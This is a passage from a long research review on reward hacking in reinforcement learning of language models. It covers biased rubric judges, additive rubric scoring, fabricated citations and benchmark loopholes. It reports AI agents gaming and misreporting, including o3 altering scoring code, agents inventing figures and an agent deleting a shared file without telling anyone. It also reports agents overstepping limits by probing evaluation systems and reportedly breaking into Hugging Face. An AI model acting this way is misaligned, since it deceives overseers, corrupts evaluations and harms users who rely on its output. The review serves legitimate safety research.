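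The two words had different effects because only "python" changed how the model did the sum. The model could write "Certainly!" and then work through the sum as before. To include "python", it wrote what looked like a program and made up the output, so the reward reinforced making up results instead of calculating them. Egashira and colleagues measured this difference by the average true advantage of answers that contain a given phrase. If those answers are better than average, rewarding the phrase tends to stall progress. If they are worse and the phrase is already common, performance tends to collapse. Rare phrases that came with worse answers usually faded without doing harm.

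By the same reasoning, a research judge that overrates summary tables may waste some training. A judge that rewards unsupported figures could do much more damage, because the agent can learn to invent figures instead of searching for them.

### Planting a bias in a rubric judge

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, planted errors in rubric scores for open-ended answers. Their system, CHERRL, uses one model in two roles. As the clean judge, it scores an answer from 0 to 1 against the rubric. As the biased judge, it reports only whether the answer has a chosen feature, with b = 1 if so and b = 0 if not. The training reward is

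biased score = clean score + 0.5 × b

An answer with a clean score of 0.6 earns 1.1 if it has the feature, more than a perfect answer without it. "Clean" means only that the score leaves out the planted bonus. When two of the researchers scored a sample of answers themselves, their scores differed from the clean judge's by 0.095 on average. The planted bonus is a much cruder fault than a real judge is likely to have, but it lets the researchers know exactly which part of the reward was undeserved.

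The researchers planted four biases, one at a time: favouring certain words, a fixed three-part format, a warm tone and self-praise. They trained Qwen3-4B with each bias on two tasks: following detailed instructions (the VerInstruct dataset) and holding medical conversations (HealthBench). The rewarded features included the word "empower" in the instruction task and closing remarks such as "feel free to ask" in the medical one.

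To date the onset of hacking, they tracked two signals at every training step:

1. The average gap between the biased and clean scores. Because the bonus is 0.5, a gap of 0.10 means that 20% of answers earned it.
2. The share of the highest-scoring answers that contain the rewarded feature.

The onset is the first step at which both smoothed signals exceed their thresholds. The researchers tried 12 pairs of thresholds, from 0.08 to 0.12 for the gap and from 15% to 30% for the share, and used the step that came up most often. The onset marks when the trick becomes common, which may be before the answers start to get worse, because the definition doesn't require the clean score to fall.

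Hacking appeared in six of the eight settings. In all six, the biased score kept rising while the clean score levelled off or fell. The odds ratio in the table measures how strongly each feature was associated with good answers early in training.

| Task | Rewarded feature | Odds ratio | Onset (step) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | Warm tone | 1.02 | 68 |
| Medical | Certain words | 0.91 | 91 |
| Instructions | Certain words | 1.09 | 116 |
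| Instructions | Fixed format | 0.86 | 301 |
| Medical | Self-praise | 0.57 | 460 |
| Instructions | Self-praise | 0.53 | 478 |
| Medical | Fixed format | – | none |
| Instructions | Warm tone | – | none |

The researchers think hacking did not appear in the last two settings because the features, such as good wishes at the end of a formatting exercise, were too rare. Longer training might still have led to hacking.

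### Why some biases surface early

Wang and colleagues calculated the odds ratio by dividing the odds that a good answer contained the feature by the odds that a poor answer did. A ratio of 1 means the feature is equally common in both. They counted an answer as good if its clean score was above 0.5, and they used only answers from the first 60 steps, before any hacking had begun. If 10% of good answers and 17% of poor ones contain self-praise, the ratio is (0.10/0.90) / (0.17/0.83) = 0.54.

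This probably matters because self-praise adds 0.5 to the reward. A good answer that scores 0.8 and ends with self-praise earns 1.3, which is probably the best score in its group, so training reinforces the praise along with the good work. A poor answer that scores 0.3 and praises itself earns 0.8, the same as a good answer without praise, so training does little to favor either. Self-praise becomes more common only after the model has produced it in enough decent answers.

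The evidence for this explanation is suggestive but limited. It comes from six runs, and the feature with the highest odds ratio was only the third to appear. The researchers also changed the size of the bonus for two of the biases and report that the pattern held, but their figures don't fully support this. With a bonus of 0.3, the medical word bias had a lower odds ratio than the format bias (0.79 against 0.88) and should have appeared later, but it appeared at step 133 and the format bias at step 316. The order was also wrong with a bonus of 1.0. These comparisons mix two tasks, so they don't refute the explanation. The arithmetic experiments support the same mechanism, since training there also amplified rare phrases that accompanied correct answers.

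How fast a trick spreads after onset seems to depend on how hard it is to perform. The share of answers using the medical word bias rose from 20% to 60% in 18 steps. The share using the fixed format took about 140 steps to rise from 20% to 30%, and changing the size of the bonus barely affected that pace. When the researchers asked the untrained model for each feature, it produced the format in 66% of attempts and the other three in at least 95%. A more capable model might therefore exploit complicated biases sooner than this one did.

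### The loss of real ability

The researchers then tested the trained models without the bonus. For the models trained on instructions, they used IFBench, a separate test of following precise instructions.

| Training | HealthBench | IFBench |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42.8 | 31.7 |
| Clean reward | 47.4 | 33.3 |
| Bias for certain words | 44.4 | 27.3 |
| Bias for warm tone | 43.2 | – |
| Bias for fixed format | – | 27.3 |
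| Bias for self-praise | 36.1 | 23.7 |

On the medical task, the biases for words and tone removed most of the improvement from clean training but left the model no worse than it started. The bias for self-praise lowered the model's score to 36.1, which is 11.3 points below clean training and 6.7 points below no training. On the instruction task, every bias that the model exploited left it worse than before training.

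Self-praise was also the last bias to appear, at steps 460 and 478. A developer who inspected answers at step 400 would probably have found little wrong, so finding few problems early in training is weak evidence that a judge is safe. In the arithmetic experiments, rare phrases that went with poor answers gradually disappeared, but a correct sum earned full marks with or without the phrase. In CHERRL, self-praise raises the score of even an excellent answer, so there is always an incentive to add it.

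The damage did not show up on Arena-Hard, a general test in which a judge model compares answers to varied requests. The model that learned self-praise from the instruction task scored 10.5, compared with 10.3 before training and 8.5 for the cleanly trained model. Wang and colleagues suspect that the judge shares some of the preferences the model had learned to satisfy.

### From short answers to research reports

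None of these experiments trained a research agent. The models answering open-ended questions had 4 to 32 billion parameters and wrote single answers without searching. Neither the Scale AI team nor CHERRL's developers report repeating their main runs with different random seeds, so the exact onsets and percentages could differ in another run. This narrowness is typical of the field. Gupta and Joshi found that 44 of the 46 studies that trained a model used one from Alibaba's Qwen family, and that none had studied scoring errors while training agents on long tasks.

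A judge of research reports has more to check, because a claim can be true and relevant but unsupported by the page it cites. If the judge checks only the topic, it would let a claim about solar manufacturers cite any page about them. Current judges can also reject citations that deserve to pass. *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* (2026) tested eight models as judges of citations in deep-research reports. On one measure of citation quality, 79.3% of the citations deserved to pass, but the judges passed between 42.9% and 72.0%.

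The paper warns that such strictness may teach an agent to hedge or cite less, because good citations too often go unrewarded, while a lenient judge is easier to exploit. It also found that judges with similar overall accuracy can differ greatly in their rates of false credit and false rejection. A developer choosing a judge for training therefore needs to know both rates, and to measure them again on the reports the agent writes as training proceeds.

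## Experiments with rubrics that leave things out

A judge that applies every criterion correctly still scores only what the rubric lists. Suppose the solar rubric gives points for capacity figures and a list of risks but deducts none for false or irrelevant claims. A model can then meet every criterion and earn full points even as its reports become longer and less accurate.

### The same judges with and without the rubric

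The second half of *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* examines this problem in the medical model trained with the strong judge. That model's training score had stayed close to the reference panel's. The panel's three judges compared the trained model's answers with the untrained model's on 500 prompts. They preferred the trained model on 85.8% of the prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when they judged without it.

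For the comparison without a rubric, each judge read the question and both answers, then rated each answer from 1 to 7. The average ratings were:

| Quality | Untrained model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

These judges still had a standard to apply, because they were given the five qualities and instructed to rate a long list with several errors below a short, accurate answer. That instruction is sensible in medicine, but it favours the untrained model's style. The fall in correctness is harder to attribute to style, because it corresponds to roughly one more wrong claim per answer on the judges' scale.

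Overall ratings fell less after training with the strong judge than with the weak one. In medicine, the rating fell by 2.26 points with the weak judge and 0.95 with the strong one. In science, it fell by 1.65 and 0.31 points, respectively. But even the science model trained with the strong judge won only 37.6% of its comparisons with the untrained model.

### Including and avoiding

Mahmoud and colleagues suspect the make-up of the rubrics. They had a language model sort 12,956 criteria by what the judge has to check. Criteria that reward including something carried 90.2% of the weight, criteria that penalise a fault carried 8.6%, and the rest fitted neither class. In a solar rubric, "states the industry's total capacity" would belong to the first class and "makes no claim that the filings contradict" to the second. Listing what a good report contains is much easier than listing all the ways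 a report can mislead.

During training, the share of "include" criteria that the model met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of "avoid" criteria it met fell slightly, from 51.6% to 49.6%. The share met rose most for safety disclaimers (from 25.6% to 60.4%), which a model can supply with a stock sentence. For specific facts, which carry almost half the total weight, it rose only from 21.1% to 33.7%.

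Answers also grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters. When the model met more "include" criteria on a given prompt, its answer tended to be longer (a correlation of 0.53) and to contain more false claims (0.20), but the proportion of false claims showed no such link. The model seems to have made more errors because it made more claims, not because each claim was more likely to be false.

The paper acknowledges that this part of the study is correlational. Length, disclaimers and accuracy all changed during the same training, so the figures can't show that the rubric's balance caused the decline. The researchers repeated the analysis on HealthBench questions, where overall quality fell by only 0.24. They link the weaker effects to HealthBench's more even rubrics, in which "avoid" criteria carry 22.5% of the weight. But the model never trained on those rubrics, and the judges who rated overall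 quality never saw them, so their balance cannot explain the smaller fall in quality.

Testing the explanation requires changing the rubric and training again. Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2026) did this in *Eat Your Precision*, using the same base model and medical questions. When GPT-5.4 judged answers without a rubric, the model trained on the ordinary rubric reward won only 3.1% of comparisons with its untrained version. Increasing the weight of the "avoid" criteria raised the win rate to 8.5%. Adding two general criteria instead, that every part of the answer be necessary and that every claim be correct, raised it to 4.3%.

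Training worked much better when the reward combined rubric coverage with the share of an answer's sentences that were both necessary and correct. The resulting model won 68.0% of comparisons. A useless or false sentence lowers this reward even if no criterion mentions the fault. The result supports the idea that rubrics lack a penalty for excess, but also shows that giving more weight to the faults they already list is not enough.

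A model may also sacrifice qualities that its rubric does mention. In *Intra-Rubric Reward Divergence*, Xia, Xu and Shi (2026) tracked separate groups of criteria while training a small model on chat requests. The total score kept rising, but the score on conciseness criteria steadily fell. The model was listing redundant material to meet other criteria, which gained it more points than it lost for being long.

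### A fixed rate for every criterion

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, published in September 2026, argues that such trades follow from adding up criteria. Under additive scoring, the expected reward is the sum of each criterion's share of the weight times the chance of meeting it. Meeting a criterion therefore adds a fixed amount, such as 0.05 for one that carries 5% of the weight, however difficult it is and whatever else the answer gets wrong.

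In medicine, recognising an emergency takes clinical reasoning that a small model may lack, while reminding a patient to drink water takes almost none. If a rubric gives both the same weight, the reminder is the easier way to score. In the solar report, listing generic risks is also easier than tracing a loss through company filings. Medical examiners have met this problem with human candidates. *Development of a dynamic clinical assessment for finals* describes the concern that a checklist lets a candidate collect many marks, miss something essential and still pass.

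The researchers trained Qwen3-4B with additive medical rubrics, using three random seeds, and measured rubric coverage and appropriateness on HealthBench. Rubric coverage is the score on criteria written for each question, which resemble those used in training. Appropriateness is the score on physician-written criteria that were not used in training, such as whether the answer states an emergency referral clearly. Coverage rose from 26.6 to 32.1, but appropriateness fell from 54.1 to 26.0.

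One test prompt reads, in full, "My baby has a fever." The trained model replied with 10,890 characters and met neither of the two physician criteria, one of which is that an emergency referral should not be too wordy to follow.

In a repeat of the experiment, appropriateness fell from 55.8 to 35.9 within the first 50 of 300 training steps, so stopping training somewhat sooner would not have prevented the drop.

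The incentive was visible even before training. The researchers edited the untrained model's answers to 300 clinical questions and measured how each edit changed the additive reward, in points out of 100:

| Edit to the answer | Change in reward |
|---|---|
| Reword it without changing the meaning | +1.1 |
| Name a relevant item without analysing it | +7.3 |
| Recommend a needless, high-risk test | +0.3 |
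| Delete the key advice | −0.9 |

Deleting the most important recommendation changed the reward no more than harmless rewording did. If the effects add, an answer that drops this advice and names one extra item gains 6.4 points. A developer can run this kind of check on a research rubric before training, for example by deleting the decisive figure from some reports and adding a fashionable term to others.

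### Other possible causes

The researchers also checked whether something other than additive scoring had caused the fall. Each trained model below used additive scoring:

| Training | Appropriateness | Coverage | Average length (characters) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.1 | 26.6 | 3,000 |
| Ordinary | 26.0 | 32.1 | 11,700 |
| Half the length limit | 27.1 | 30.4 | 6,800 |
| Critical criteria weighted three times as heavily | 25.3 | 32.0 | 12,400 |
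| Weak penalty for drift | 27.9 | 27.7 | 12,300 |
| Strong penalty for drift | 49.3 | 28.4 | 4,100 |

Cutting the length by 42% undid almost none of the harm. But the shorter answers were still more than twice as long as the untrained model's, so this test doesn't rule out that most of the harm comes from the first few thousand extra characters.

The weak penalty for drift (a Kullback–Leibler penalty with a coefficient of 0.01) left appropriateness low. The strong one (0.04) restored most of it but also prevented most of the learning, and coverage rose by only 1.8 points.

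To test the training data, the researchers had the model imitate finished answers from the same data collection instead of training it by RL. Its appropriateness rose to 66.3. Those answers were the best of six by rubric score, so selecting answers with a rubric did no harm here, and the harm appeared only when RL let the model keep searching for ways to raise the score.

The test of judges is less complete, because the researchers never changed the judge used in training. DeepSeek-V4-Pro produced the scores above, and GPT-5.6-luna ranked the models in nearly the same order. A judge from the same family as the training judge also found higher coverage and lower appropriateness, though appropriateness fell by only 8.2 points. Before training, the training judge passed the answer and DeepSeek-V4-Pro failed it on 27.5% of all the physician criteria checked. After training, the share was about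 45%. The model may therefore have learned to exploit the training judge's errors as well as the additive rule. The additive rule still matters, because changing it improved the model even with the same training judge.

### Criteria that must hold together

The proposed fix, called ProRubric, sorts a rubric's criteria into two to five groups before training. An answer earns a group's combined weight only if it meets every criterion in the group. Each group also has a failure clause, which names a fault that cancels the group's points whatever else the answer contains.

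In an invented example with a solar rubric, the decisive fact is that import duties, rather than overcapacity, caused most of the largest manufacturer's loss. The long report misses this fact, which appears in a company filing, but the focused report finds it.

| Group | Criterion | Weight | Long report | Focused report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Profits | States from filings how profits changed | 3 | 1 | 1 |
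| Profits | Finds that duties caused most of the largest loss | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Market | Gives capacity figures | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Market | Gives demand figures | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Presentation | Names the leading manufacturers | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Presentation | Lists risks | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Presentation | Includes a summary table | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| **Additive reward** | | | **0.80** | **0.70** |
| **Grouped reward** | | | **0.50** | **0.70** |

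Under additive scoring, the long report's points for its list of risks and summary table make up for the missing cause, so GRPO would reinforce it over the focused report. Training favours the focused report under grouped scoring, because the long report loses all 5 points for profits.

Grouping also changes which improvement raises the reward more. Suppose the model reports profits correctly 90% of the time and finds the cause 20% of the time, and that the two are independent. Finding the cause ten percentage points more often adds 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02 to the additive reward, but 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.045 to the grouped one. The same improvement in reporting profits adds 0.03 to the additive reward and 0.01 to the grouped one.

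A failure clause for the profits group might cancel its points if the report attributes the loss to overcapacity. Without the clause, a report could mention the duties in a late paragraph, name overcapacity as the cause in its summary, and still meet every criterion. In the medical experiments, recommending the unnecessary test lowered the score by 5.8 points under ProRubric, whereas the additive reward had not penalised it. Deleting the key advice lowered the score by only 2.2 points, so the new reward remained fairly insensitive to the worst omission.

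### A partial recovery

These are the medical results for the different ways of combining the criteria:

| Scoring used in training | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Additive | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Grouped, original wording | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| ProRubric without failure clauses | 34.5 | 34.9 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 |
| One overall score for the whole rubric | 36.7 | 34.9 |
| No training | 54.1 | 26.6 |

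Grouping the criteria without changing any of them recovered 8.9 of the 28.1 points lost. This is the best evidence that additive scoring caused part of the drop. Brevity can't explain ProRubric's gain, since its answers averaged 9,800 characters but scored almost ten points higher than the 6,800-character answers from the length test.

In medicine, a judge that read the whole rubric and gave one overall score did as well as ProRubric. The results are therefore evidence against adding up separately scored criteria, but they don't show that strict groups are the best alternative. ProRubric had a clearer advantage in science, where it recovered 7.5 points on a similar measure, while an overall score or grouping with the original wording recovered at most 3.2.

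ProRubric still left the model 17.3 points below where it started. One reason is that it adds the groups' scores together. In the paper's example of a patient with neck and abdominal pain after a car accident, 32 criteria form four groups. The group for recognising an emergency carries 59 of 233 points, so an answer that fails to send the patient to urgent care can still earn 75% of the reward. In the solar example, the long report still earns half the maximum reward despite missing the main cause of the loss. *KWBench* (2026), a test of professional work, is stricter and gives a task zero if any mandatory criterion fails.

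Stricter rules can leave a model with little to learn from. When the researchers merged all the criteria into a single group, every rollout received the same reward in about two-thirds of the sets, which gives GRPO no training signal. Adding the weak drift penalty to ProRubric worked better. The resulting model scored 48.0 on appropriateness and 30.5 on coverage, with answers of about 4,900 characters. It kept about half of ProRubric's gain in coverage and lost only 6.1 points of appropriateness.

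### Whether a judge without a rubric is a better guide

A judge without a rubric is arguably just another proxy, with its own biases, and its instructions affect the results. Ryu and colleagues trained one experimental model that won 20.7% of comparisons with the untrained model when the judge was given the instructions Mahmoud and colleagues had used, but 88.6% when it was given another team's. They report no such check for the model trained on the ordinary rubric reward, so its win rate of 3.1% may also depend heavily on the wording.

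Some evidence from human experts supports overall comparisons over rubrics. In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked practising lawyers to assess legal work that a model had written at three intended levels of quality. The lawyers' assessments had an average correlation of 0.908 with the intended order when they compared pairs, but 0.150 when they scored the same work with rubrics. However, *SoK* (2026), a review of legal grading, points out that the prompts used to create the three levels changed every aspect of quality together. The lawyers therefore did not have to choose between a fuller answer and a more focused one, which is the choice that rubric training creates.

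Two model judges disagreed about which model gave better science answers. Without a rubric, DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred the additively trained model in 262 of 300 comparisons and the untrained one in 3. GPT-5.6-luna preferred the untrained model in 151 and the trained one in 15, with no clear preference in the rest. The trained model's answers covered more of what the questions asked for. But at most 1% of the answers DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred passed its own separate check for padding and repetition, compared with 35 to 42% of the untrained model's answers. The judges seem to disagree about how much extra length is acceptable for a more complete answer, and users could reasonably disagree too.

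On writing tasks, both judges preferred the trained model almost every time, and a general version of the appropriateness score rose by 16.0 points. So judges without a rubric don't automatically reject the results of rubric training. The researchers can't yet explain why writing improved, because the writing rubrics also rewarded material nobody had requested.

Both judges and the physician criteria support the medical finding. The judges preferred the untrained model in 65.7% and 93.6% of the comparisons with a clear winner. On a separate set of medical answers, DeepSeek-V4-Pro agreed with physicians' verdicts almost as well as the average physician did (0.62 against 0.65 on a scale up to 1). However, no physician assessed the trained models' answers.

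Research reports may resemble the science case more than the medical one, because users sometimes ask for breadth. On ResearchQA, which scores how fully an answer covers a scholarly question, ProRubric scored 61.1 and additive training 62.9. ProRubric's answers tended to summarise the main methods and sometimes left out niche ones that the additive model listed. Such omissions could be a serious flaw in a literature survey, but would matter much less in a solar report that correctly explains why profits fell.

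## Observation of released models and agents

In the experiments above, the researchers chose the rewards, so they could trace a behaviour back to its reward. People who study a released model usually don't know what its developers rewarded. They can catch the model inventing a source or tampering with a test, but they have to infer why. METR, a research group that tests how well AI models work on their own, notes in a footnote to *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) that a model under evaluation receives no reward for its score. METR treats cheating on its tests as evidence that cheating was rewarded during training.

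### Invented citations

AgentScope's finance agent invented data during training. Training may also teach ordinary chat models to fabricate citations, because a judge that doesn't look up sources gives a fake one as much credit as a real one. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (Naboulsi, 2026) tested this idea on open models whose developers had published a copy from each stage of training. Naboulsi pre-registered the study, publishing the predictions and analysis plan before querying any model.

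The twelve models came from three families. Each family had a base model, trained only to continue text, and three post-trained versions: one after supervised fine-tuning on example answers, one after training on preferences, and the final release. They answered 900 questions on US federal case law, scientific literature and medicine. In each subject, 100 questions concerned well-known works, 100 concerned real but rarely cited works, and 100 had no correct citation, so any citation a model gave was invented.

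Each model answered every question under four prompts, without search tools. One was the plain question, one also asked for at least two citations, one added that admitting uncertainty was better than giving a wrong citation, and one asked for a long answer without mentioning sources. Software looked up the citations in databases, and a judge with web access checked those the software could not confirm. The table gives the estimated share of answers with at least one fabricated citation.

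| Models | Plain question | Asked for citations | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 9.0% | 0.8% | −8.3 points |
| Post-trained | 34.2% | 73.7% | +39.5 points |

The two changes differ by 47.8 points. Length explains only part of the rise, because post-trained models fabricated citations in about 45% of answers when the prompt asked for a long answer but did not mention sources.

The base models seldom cited anything, so their low rates don't mean that they were careful. One base model gave a citation in 5.3% of its answers, while its final release did so in 76.3%. Naboulsi later added three models, including the base version of Qwen2.5-72B, which fabricated more when asked for citations (71.7%, up from 47.8%). The difference between the groups then fell to 41.5 points, but the rise in post-trained models hardly changed.

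### Whether a reward caused the fabrication

Naboulsi had predicted that post-training would raise fabrication most on questions about rarely cited works. A model probably can't recall a correct citation for these works, just as it can't for a question that has no correct citation. If ignorance alone caused fabrication, the model should behave similarly on both kinds of question. The prediction failed, because fabrication rose about as steeply on well-known works as on rarely cited ones, where it went from 4.8% in base models to 56.7% in the final releases. Across fifteen models, the estimated rise was slightly larger for well-known works.

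This failure is only weak evidence against reward hacking. A judge that never looks up sources would reward invented citations on every kind of question, so training with it could teach a general habit of inventing them.

The timing is harder to explain if reward is the main cause. The odds of a fabricated citation were about 10 times those of the base models after supervised fine-tuning and 17 times after preference training, and they did not rise further in the final stage. Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to imitate example answers and uses no reward, so most of the increase came before the models received any reward. A reward could still have had an indirect influence if the examples came from models trained on one.

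Plain instruction-following could also explain the results. Post-training teaches a model to do what users ask, and a model without search tools can only meet a request for two citations by recalling them or making them up. Across the twelve models, the prompt saying that uncertainty was better than a wrong citation cut the share of answers with citations from 67.7% to 31.9%, which also suggests that the models were following instructions. Naboulsi's verdict on reward hacking is "possibly, but not proven", because settling the question would require changing the reward during training, as the experiments with planted biases did.

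Naboulsi also built a simple scoring model that used only surface features of citations, such as their number and format. It scored post-trained answers higher than base answers in 86% of pairs from a model family it had not been trained on. This fell to 52% when both answers had the same number of citations, so the higher scores reflected quantity. The result shows what a reward for citing would encourage, but not that the developers of these models used one. Some developers of research agents do reward quantity, as Zhu and colleagues partly do with their citation term.

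The exact rates are uncertain. In a sample that Naboulsi labelled by hand, the checking system found 78% of the fabricated citations, and 22% of its fabrication verdicts were wrong. Under the original scoring plan, which trusted every citation that the database software confirmed, the main difference was 33.5 points instead of 47.8. Both differences are large enough that measurement error is unlikely to explain the whole effect.

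Naboulsi found that the internal activations of one of the smaller models contained information that distinguished real from fabricated citations. A probe, a simple classifier trained on these activations, ranked a fabricated citation above a real one 89% of the time on new questions. But a probe trained on general true and false statements did no better than chance on citations. Naboulsi cautions that these results do not show that the model knew it was inventing sources.

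A research agent that searches for real sources instead of relying on memory can still hallucinate. Naboulsi cites Magesh and colleagues (2025), who found that commercial legal research tools hallucinated 17 to 33% of the time even after searching a database of cases.

### METR's tests of AI research tasks

In 2025, METR tested o3, then a new OpenAI model, on tasks in which an agent writes and runs code and a program scores the result. It caught o3 cheating in 0.7% of runs on HCAST, a broad collection of tasks. Cheating was more than 43 times as common on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, which implies a rate of roughly 30%. On one RE-Bench task, o3 eventually cheated in every run. It altered the scoring code, found the stored answer, or exploited other faults in the set-up.

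METR suggests several reasons for the difference. In the RE-Bench tasks, the model could see the whole scoring function, which made it easier to bypass and may have given the model the idea of bypassing it. The tasks were also harder, and the software around the model was different.

Misunderstanding does not explain all of the cheating. In one case, METR asked o3 ten times whether its plan followed the user's intention, and o3 answered no every time. On some other tasks, it reliably answered yes. On one task, telling o3 not to cheat had almost no effect. When the prompt presented the same task as helping scientists with research that had real consequences, o3 still cheated in 14 of 20 attempts, though METR notes the scenario was obviously contrived. METR also paid people for high scores on its tasks and knows of only one who cheated in a similar way.

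These figures are mainly of historical interest because o3 is several generations old, but they are still useful evidence that a model can recognise a shortcut as unwanted and take it anyway.

### The newest measurements

The latest models cheat much less on one new independent test. In December 2026, the AI security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which includes a benchmark of how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, with results for 20 models. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five repeats of each variant. *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (InternetUA, 2026), a Ukrainian news report, gives the scores for Claude and Grok.

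| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

The gap between the top and bottom of the table is far too large to be chance, but the order at the top is less certain. If each scenario had only one variant, a model would have 125 runs, and a rate of 0.8% would be a single case of cheating. Some scenarios must have more variants, since 4.1% of 125 is not a whole number, but a few runs could still change the order.

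A new model is not necessarily honest. Gray Swan's reports on Gemini 4 Hydrogen and GPT-6.2 Astra are dated five days apart, but the rates they give differ by a factor of more than 20. The developers' training methods probably matter more than the release date, but the test doesn't show which methods worked.

Gray Swan also counts more than reward hacking in the strict sense. In one example Faisal describes, an agent had to free up space in shared file storage. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion. An agent might do this because deletions earned reward in training, or because it was careless. Since the scenarios are ordinary tasks, a low rate on them does not show that a model would look up a profit margin instead of inventing one.

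Harder tests a few months earlier gave worse results. In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported on cheating in its cybersecurity evaluations. According to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, one model faced a task that was impossible because staff had misconfigured it. The model ran code on an outside service to try to reach AISI's evaluation systems. The same month, according to InternetUA, a group of OpenAI agents escaped a controlled test and broke into the AI platform Hugging Face while looking for the answers to an evaluation.

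AgentScope saw its agent cheat by inventing figures when failing data services blocked the honest route. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), an overview from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, likewise concludes that models may cheat more severely when they are stuck. CyberScoop reports that AISI found no link between a model's capability and its tendency to cheat.

### How much cheating goes unseen

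All of these rates depend on someone noticing the cheating. METR compared two ways of finding it in RE-Bench runs by an older Claude model: inspecting runs with suspiciously high scores, and having a second model read the transcripts. Both methods found the same two cases. The second model found two more, and inspecting high scores found one that the second model had missed.

If the two methods missed cases independently, a standard estimate of the total would be 3 × 4 / 2 = 6, one more than the five cases found. But both methods probably miss some of the same cases, such as subtle cheating that raises a score only slightly, so the true number could be higher. METR thinks its counts may be significant underestimates.

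Asking a model whether it cheated is an unreliable way to detect cheating. In AISI's experiments, models did not consistently admit to attempted cheating, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. The Decoder notes that the cheating rates AISI reported are lower bounds, because AISI's automated monitor may have missed cases.

Training models not to cheat can also make cheating harder to detect. Penalising the cheating that a monitor catches discourages cheating overall, but it also favours forms that the monitor misses. METR therefore warned in 2025 that a fall in blatant cheating would require closer checks. The low rates in Gray Swan's table may reflect more honest models, better-hidden cheating, or both.

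*Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (2026) plants loopholes whose use a program can detect, to avoid relying on a reader's judgement. This gives reliable counts of how often agents use the planted loopholes, but not of how often they use unknown ones.

Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 public complaints about AI agents in ordinary use. A language model labelled 217 of them, or 6.0%, as reward hacking. Nobody has verified the complaints or counted the tasks that went well, so they can't be used to estimate how often agents reward hack. They also leave out every case where the user was fooled, such as an invented figure in a solar report that no reader checked.

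### Benchmarks that agents can pass without solving the task

Zeng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments*, measured how many tasks agents could pass by cheating. They took 1,860 tasks from five benchmarks in which agents work at the command line, and told three leading models to pass the tests without doing the work. The models could not see the scoring code, but succeeded on 409 tasks, or 22%. On Terminal Bench 2.0, which developers widely use to compare new models, they succeeded on 47 of 89 tasks.

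The counts depend on how the researchers classify the attempts. An earlier version of the work, *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* (2026), gives 323 of 1,968 tasks overall and only 13 of 89 for Terminal Bench 2.0. Both versions report 3,632 successful cheating attempts, so the difference probably comes from how the researchers selected and counted tasks.

An attacker with access to the scoring code can do much more. In *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) built an automated auditor called BenchJack and ran it on ten popular agent benchmarks. It got near-perfect scores on nine of them without solving any tasks. It found 219 faults, including answers that agents could reach during the test and scoring programs that relied on output the agent could alter.

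These audits show what is possible when a model is told to cheat, but they don't show how models behave when told to solve the task. Models do sometimes find the same weaknesses without being asked. Wang, Li and colleagues cite the coding model IQuest-Coder-V1, whose developers reported a score of 81.4% on the benchmark SWE-bench. The model had copied about a quarter of its correct answers from the recorded history of the software it was supposed to repair.

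Some scoring programs make mistakes even when nobody is trying to cheat. *Veritas* (2026) examined the official scoring of several benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Tasks examined | Fault |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE | 106 | 36 give full marks to a correct fix with one part removed |
| Agents' Last Exam | 82 | 27 accept a wrong answer or reject a correct one |
| MCP-Atlas | 500 | 72 change their verdict on identical input |

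On the faulty DeepSWE tasks, an agent that repairs most of a problem and stops can get the same score as one that finishes. Training on such tasks would not encourage the agent to finish. MCP-Atlas uses a model as its judge, and the judge's verdicts vary randomly, which slows training but does not necessarily misdirect it. The judge also rejected a correct paraphrase on 47 tasks. This could do more harm, because it may teach a model to copy the expected wording.

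### Reinforcement learning and attention to the grader

A model could cheat out of narrow habit, such as skipping difficult tests, without any idea of how its work is scored. It could also act on its beliefs about the grader, the model or program that scores it. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, by Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI and Apollo Research, calls this reward-seeking. In one example, a model late in its training had to produce a random odd number. A stray block of data in the prompt described a grader that rewarded even numbers, and the model answered 4.

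Models may distrust claims in a prompt, so the researchers changed the models' beliefs through training. They took two copies of the same model and trained each on invented articles and textbooks. The first copy's documents implied that graders reward one style of code while another authority, such as the user or OpenAI's leadership, prefers the opposite style. The second copy's documents reversed the two preferences. The researchers then compared how often each copy used the first style:

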